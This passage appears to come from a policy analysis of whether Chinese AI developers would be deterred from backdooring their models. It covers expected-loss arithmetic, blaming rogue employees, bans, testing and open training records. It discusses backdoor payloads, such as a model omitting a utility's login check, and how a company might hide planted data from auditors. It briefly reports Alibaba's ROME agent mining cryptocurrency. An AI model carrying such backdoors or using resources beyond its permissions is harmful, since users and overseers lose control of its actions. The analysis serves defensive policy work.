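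These controls also slow down research, and *AI Integrity* doubts that market incentives alone will lead companies to invest enough in them. But the controls make it harder to steal trade secrets or waste computing time, so a company might adopt them even if it never thought about backdoors.

Requiring a second approval would also hinder an intelligence agency, because recruiting one engineer would no longer be enough. The obvious way around this is to recruit someone senior, since executives can often override security controls and give a plausible business reason for unusual access.

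### What is known about DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot

Some of the best public evidence about Alibaba's controls comes from its report on ROME, an AI agent that mined cryptocurrency. At least one Alibaba team kept logs good enough to trace the mining to the agent, but those logs don't show who could edit the training data.

In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret access keys. DeepSeek closed off access after Wiz contacted the company. The database belonged to the hosted service, so the training systems may have been better protected.

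Neither company disclosed the system prompts of its leading models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). That is weak evidence about training, because a company can keep its prompts private and still strictly control its data.

Moonshot may have to reveal more if its planned share sale in Hong Kong goes ahead, because prospectuses there usually describe a company's risk management and internal controls. But these descriptions are often general, and a customer would need to know who can change Kimi's training data and who has to approve the changes.

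### Blaming an employee

Because insiders sometimes do act alone, a guilty company can plausibly claim that one of them did. In the base example, suppose the company persuades customers to blame an employee in half of the cases where investigators would otherwise have proved its own intent. It then loses $3 billion in those cases instead of $10 billion, because customers still blame it for carelessness. Its expected loss falls from $1.65 billion to

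0.3 × (0.25 × $10 billion + 0.25 × $3 billion + 0.5 × $1 billion) = $1.13 billion.

Blaming a rogue employee works best if the employee stays anonymous, since nobody can then contradict the company. The people xAI blamed have not publicly given their side, whereas Tian, whom ByteDance sued, disputed the company's account. If a developer's records show who made and approved each change, the developer cannot claim not to know who was responsible. It has to identify someone, and an engineer who was following orders would have a strong reason to say so.

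Records can still mislead, even if an outside party holds a copy that the company cannot alter, because a manager might order the backdoor in person or use a subordinate's account.

A company that expects to blame a backdoor on an employee benefits from keeping poor records, while an honest company wants good ones because they may be the only way to show that an employee acted alone. Customers could encourage better records by punishing a developer as heavily for not knowing who changed its model as for changing it deliberately. If every developer that blamed an unidentified employee lost the full $10 billion, the expected loss would return to $1.65 billion. But a foreign intelligence service that wanted to disgrace an honest developer could then do more damage with a single agent.

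## How bans and presumed guilt change what is left to lose

A developer can lose only the business it still has in a backdoor scandal. If a government bans Moonshot or Alibaba from a market for being Chinese, the company loses that market whether or not it ever plants a backdoor. The same is true of customers who already refuse to use its models, so the last of the six premises is false for that part of the business.

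### Marginal deterrence

Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, argued that only an additional punishment discourages a worse crime, an effect he called marginal deterrence. If minor assault and murder both carry the death penalty, the law gives someone who has committed an assault no further reason not to kill. Similarly, a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Stigler added that convicting innocent people encourages crime because it shrinks the difference between what the guilty and the innocent can expect.

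A ban based on nationality has this effect whatever its purpose, since it treats clean and guilty developers alike. Suppose bans have already taken half of what the company in the running example would lose in a scandal. Proof of intent now costs it $5 billion and unproven suspicion $0.5 billion, so the expected loss is

0.3 × (0.5 × $5 billion + 0.5 × $0.5 billion) = $0.83 billion,

down from $1.65 billion. That is still more than the $0.5 billion gain. The deterrent fails once bans have taken about 70 percent of the business at stake.

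Halving the losses raises the chance of discovery needed to deter the company from about 9 percent to about 18 percent, so the ban changes its decision only for backdoors whose chance of discovery falls between those figures. The company would have planted a backdoor with a 1 percent chance of discovery even without the ban, and it would still avoid one with a 30 percent chance. A state order makes the ban matter more. If refusing the order would cost the company $1 billion, it would refuse without the ban, when the expected loss from complying is $1.65 billion, but comply once the ban cuts that loss to $0.83 billion.

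A ban that managers merely expect can have the same effect. If they see an even chance of losing all their foreign business before anyone could find a backdoor, the expected loss from planting one is again about $0.83 billion. But this assumes that a clean record would not make a ban less likely. If they think a scandal would make a possible ban certain, the threat of a ban gives them another reason not to plant a backdoor.

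### Huawei and Kaspersky

Governments have excluded Huawei and the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky without publicly proving that either had planted a backdoor. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, according to the joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China.

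The formal exclusions came later, for different reasons. In August 2018 Australia barred vendors from its 5G networks if a foreign government was likely to be able to direct them, which in practice meant Huawei and ZTE. The same month, Congress restricted federal purchases of Huawei equipment. The US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, mainly over alleged violations of sanctions on Iran. In July 2020 Britain ordered phone companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, arguing that American chip restrictions had made the security of Huawei's future products too hard to assess.

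Huawei's revenue kept growing through 2020, then fell by 29 percent in 2021 to about 637 billion yuan. Most of the drop came from phones and other consumer devices, whose sales halved after the United States cut off Huawei's chip supply and the company sold its Honor phone brand. Sales to telecom carriers, the business that the network bans targeted, fell by 7 percent. By 2024 total revenue had recovered to about 862 billion yuan. A large home market had protected Huawei, so it still had a great deal to lose.

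Kaspersky's exclusion began in September 2017, when the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove its software. The department cited ties between some Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, and the Russian state's power to compel the company's help. Kaspersky responded by letting outsiders review its source code and moving much of its customers' data processing to Switzerland. Its North American sales fell by about a quarter in 2018, but its worldwide revenue rose 4 percent to $726 million.

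In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's products from the US market, and the company closed its American business. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article about policy toward Chinese models, the department reasoned that Russian law compelled Kaspersky to cooperate with the intelligence services. The department therefore considered the company's antivirus software, which had deep access to users' computers, an unacceptable risk however well it performed.

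A Moonshot executive could learn from Kaspersky's experience that opening the company to inspection may not save its American business if the objection is to the government it answers to, but that most of its customers elsewhere may stay. A proven backdoor would therefore still be very expensive.

### Restrictions on Chinese models

The measures now in force mostly cover governments and their contractors. Those that would affect ordinary companies are still proposals.

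| Measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek bans in Taiwan, Australia, the Czech Republic and several South Korean ministries | Government use | Imposed in 2025 |
| DeepSeek bans in Texas, New York, Virginia and other US states | State government devices | Imposed from early 2025 |
| US defense act for fiscal 2026 | Chinese AI in the Pentagon and its contracts; DeepSeek in intelligence agencies | Law since December 2025 |
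| Homeland Security order | DeepSeek products in federal civilian agencies | In effect since July 2026 |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Chinese AI in all federal agencies | Bill introduced in June 2025 |
| Open-source AI bill | Promotion of American models and publicity about the risks of Chinese ones | Advancing in Congress in September 2026 |
| General ban on advanced Chinese models | American companies | Floated in July 2026, not adopted |
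| Disclosure rule | American companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion in November 2026 |
| House committees' proposed bar | Federal contract work and sensitive critical infrastructure | Recommended in November 2026 |

The early bans on government devices were mainly a response to DeepSeek's app and the data it collects. The defense act goes much further. It became law on December 18, 2025, according to *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) by the law firm Crowell & Moring. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, notes that the act names DeepSeek and its parent, the investment firm High Flyer, but also covers AI from any company based in China. The act therefore applies to Alibaba and Moonshot, although no one has accused them of a backdoor.

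The act gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove the covered systems, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks AI laws. Contractors may not use them for Pentagon work. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes case-by-case waivers for research, testing and some national security work. A separate section of the act requires the Director of National Intelligence to issue guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems.

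The No Adversarial AI Act would extend restrictions to every federal agency. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, an agency would need approval from Congress and the White House budget office before buying or using AI from a company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. The bill does not appear to have become law. The open-source bill relies on persuasion instead. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes it as promoting American open models and publicizing the risks of Chinese ones.

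The idea of a general ban gained momentum after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials had drawn up four measures against Chinese models in 2025. Three were adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, issuing a security advisory, and using powers over domestic supply chains. The fourth was an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who opposed new regulation blocked all four.

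The White House then finished a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, a newsletter article by CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), reports that as of mid-October the administration had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for copying American models. Zhipu was already on the list for other reasons.

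In November Reuters reported that the Treasury Department and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The report, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), says the aim was to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

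The House committees' report that month made 12 recommendations. Besides the ban on contract work and sensitive infrastructure, they include an American open-weight program, a standard for tracing where models come from, and systematic testing of Chinese models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

### How much business is left

These measures have left the Chinese developers with most of what they had to lose. American defense and intelligence agencies were never likely to be big customers. The three models that handled the most text on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese, according to AsiaOne. A US government website had even used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

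If restrictions have so far cost the example company 5 percent of the business at stake, its expected loss is still $1.57 billion. Private customers who already avoid Chinese models would add to that 5 percent, but nobody has measured how many there are.

A broader ban on hosting Chinese models could cost Moonshot much more, because it would end the company's revenue-sharing talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Even then, companies in Asia, Africa, Latin America and much of Europe could keep using Kimi. The loss would approach 70 percent, the level at which the deterrent fails, only if other large markets adopted similar bans or if most of Moonshot's foreign income came from the United States.

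Public accusations can weaken the deterrent even without a ban. A source in Axios' July report described a push to highlight potential backdoors in Chinese models. If officials describe every Chinese model as probably backdoored, customers who believe them will drop innocent developers along with guilty ones. Publishing test results for individual models would give a developer a reason to do better than its competitors.

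### Keeping models away from valuable targets

A ban also reduces what a saboteur can gain. If utilities and their contractors stop using Qwen, a backdoor that makes it leave out a utility's login check is worthless. If the ban reduces the gain and the expected loss by the same proportion, the company's decision does not change. In the example, halving both leaves a gain of $0.25 billion and an expected loss of $0.83 billion, the same ratio as before.

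A ban limited to sensitive users can do better than that. Suppose defense contractors and utilities make up 5 percent of a developer's foreign business but 80 percent of what a backdoor would be worth to a spy. Excluding them lowers the gain from $0.5 billion to $0.1 billion, while the expected loss falls only to $1.57 billion. The developer has far more reason not to plant a backdoor than it had without a ban. The defense act is mostly a ban of this kind, and so is the committees' proposal for critical infrastructure.

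In practice a ban cannot separate sensitive users this neatly. Just Security's article on testing points out that code written for a start-up may later end up with a defense contractor. A ban on sensitive uses also depends on knowing which models went into a product, and Cursor's customers did not know this at first.

Supporters of a wider ban can reasonably reply that they never relied on the developer's fear of scandal. Someone who does not run a model does not need to deter its developer. Before the ban, a narrow payload had an expected cost to the developer of only $55 million, so halving this to $28 million gives up very little protection. Any loss of deterrence mainly affects users outside the ban, such as a hospital in Jakarta that still runs Qwen.

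The committees' reasons unrelated to backdoors are dependence on subsidized models, the copying of American ones, and powerful hacking abilities that anyone can download. Their report cites public accounts of an attacker who broke into South Korean banks with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A ban on American companies using DeepSeek would not have stopped that attacker. But the experience with Huawei supports the committees' argument for acting early, since Congress ended up paying to remove equipment it had warned about years before.

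Critics of a ban doubt that it would work because so many copies of the models are already in circulation. The Next Web adds that a ban could conflict with free-speech law and hurt start-ups that depend on the models. The Just Security article that favored regulation over a ban reports that a group of 179 AI companies, later joined by OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon, urged the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Many of these companies use or sell open models, so they had a commercial interest in the outcome, as do closed-model developers, who would benefit from a ban.

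### Access that depends on conduct

A government can also let Chinese models into its market on conditions that a developer can meet if it doesn't backdoor its models, so that the developer still has market access to lose. The safety tests proposed in Just Security for both American and Chinese models would work this way. China already screens models before their public release there, though mainly for political content.

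A regulator would not need to prove intent before withdrawing a model. Assume that half of the company's losses in the running example would come from the regulated market. If someone finds a backdoor but cannot prove who meant it, the company still loses that whole market, worth $5 billion, plus $0.5 billion from suspicion elsewhere. Its expected loss is

0.3 × (0.5 × $10 billion + 0.5 × $5.5 billion) = $2.33 billion,

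compared with $0.83 billion if the market were closed to it from the start.

Stigler's point about convicting the innocent applies here too. If the tests wrongly excluded one clean developer in five, the company would have a 20 percent chance of losing the regulated market even if it planted no backdoor. The expected loss from planting one would then fall to about $2.03 billion.

The choice of standards also affects what a developer has left to lose. Just Security's article on testing proposes measuring backdoors, resistance to manipulation and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, and says that no current Chinese model would come close to passing. It argues that a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allies, and that test results would make later restrictions easier to defend. But if a developer fails because its model repeats Beijing's account of Tiananmen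 Square, it has already lost the market and has less reason to avoid a backdoor. The test amounts to a ban based on origin if the company cannot change this without breaking Chinese rules, but a company that can publish a separate version for foreigners still has something to gain by complying.

*Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) analyzes how to set penalties when people can choose between more and less harmful acts. In their model, the penalty for less harmful acts should rise more slowly than the harm, and the law should permit some very minor ones. A regulator following this logic might require a warning label for political bias and save exclusion for serious security failures.

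Someone also has to test the models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot announced the model. It measured hacking ability, which doesn't show whether K3 contains a backdoor. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that K3 performed well below other leading models. Just Security's article on testing estimates that $60 million a year would pay for robust testing, including regular evaluations of Chinese models. It also reports that Microsoft, according to its own documentation, has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, which include Chinese open-weight ones. The abandoned executive order would have given hosts like Microsoft a strong reason to test them, because a breach would have created legal problems for the hosts themselves.

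A disclosure rule may drive some customers away from every Chinese developer, leaving those developers with less to lose, but it also helps the remaining customers react to a scandal. If the rule cost the company 10 percent of its business but made any later losses on the rest 20 percent larger, the expected loss would rise slightly, to $1.78 billion. According to Just Security's article, labels are meaningless without public test results, because a buyer who reads "contains Qwen" learns nothing about whether Qwen is safe.

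Open training records would raise the expected loss the most. If developers had to give an outside auditor their training data and a log of who had changed it before they could enter the regulated market, investigators might prove intent in 90 percent of discovered cases instead of half. The records could also help investigators find narrow payloads, because planted examples are easier to recognize in the data than in the finished model. In the table, the assumed chance of finding a narrow payload rises from 1 percent to 10 percent with these records.

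| Rule in half of the market | Expected loss, base example | Expected loss, narrow payload |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | $1.65 billion | $0.055 billion |
| Ban by origin | $0.83 billion | $0.028 billion |
| Disclosure by users | $1.78 billion | $0.059 billion |
| Access depends on tests | $2.33 billion | $0.078 billion |
| Access depends on open training records | $2.87 billion | $0.96 billion |

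Of these rules, only open records could raise the expected loss from a narrow payload above the $0.5 billion gain, and only if they raised the chance of discovery to at least about 5 percent. That is a demanding assumption, because a guilty company would try to leave the planted examples out of the records it hands over. The auditor could not easily check that the records were complete, since retraining a model as large as Kimi K3 from them would be very expensive.

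Developers might also refuse the bargain. Even an honest developer has trade secrets to protect, and after what happened to Kaspersky, it may doubt that Washington will keep its side. A promise of access gives a company a reason not to backdoor its models only if the company believes the government will honor it.
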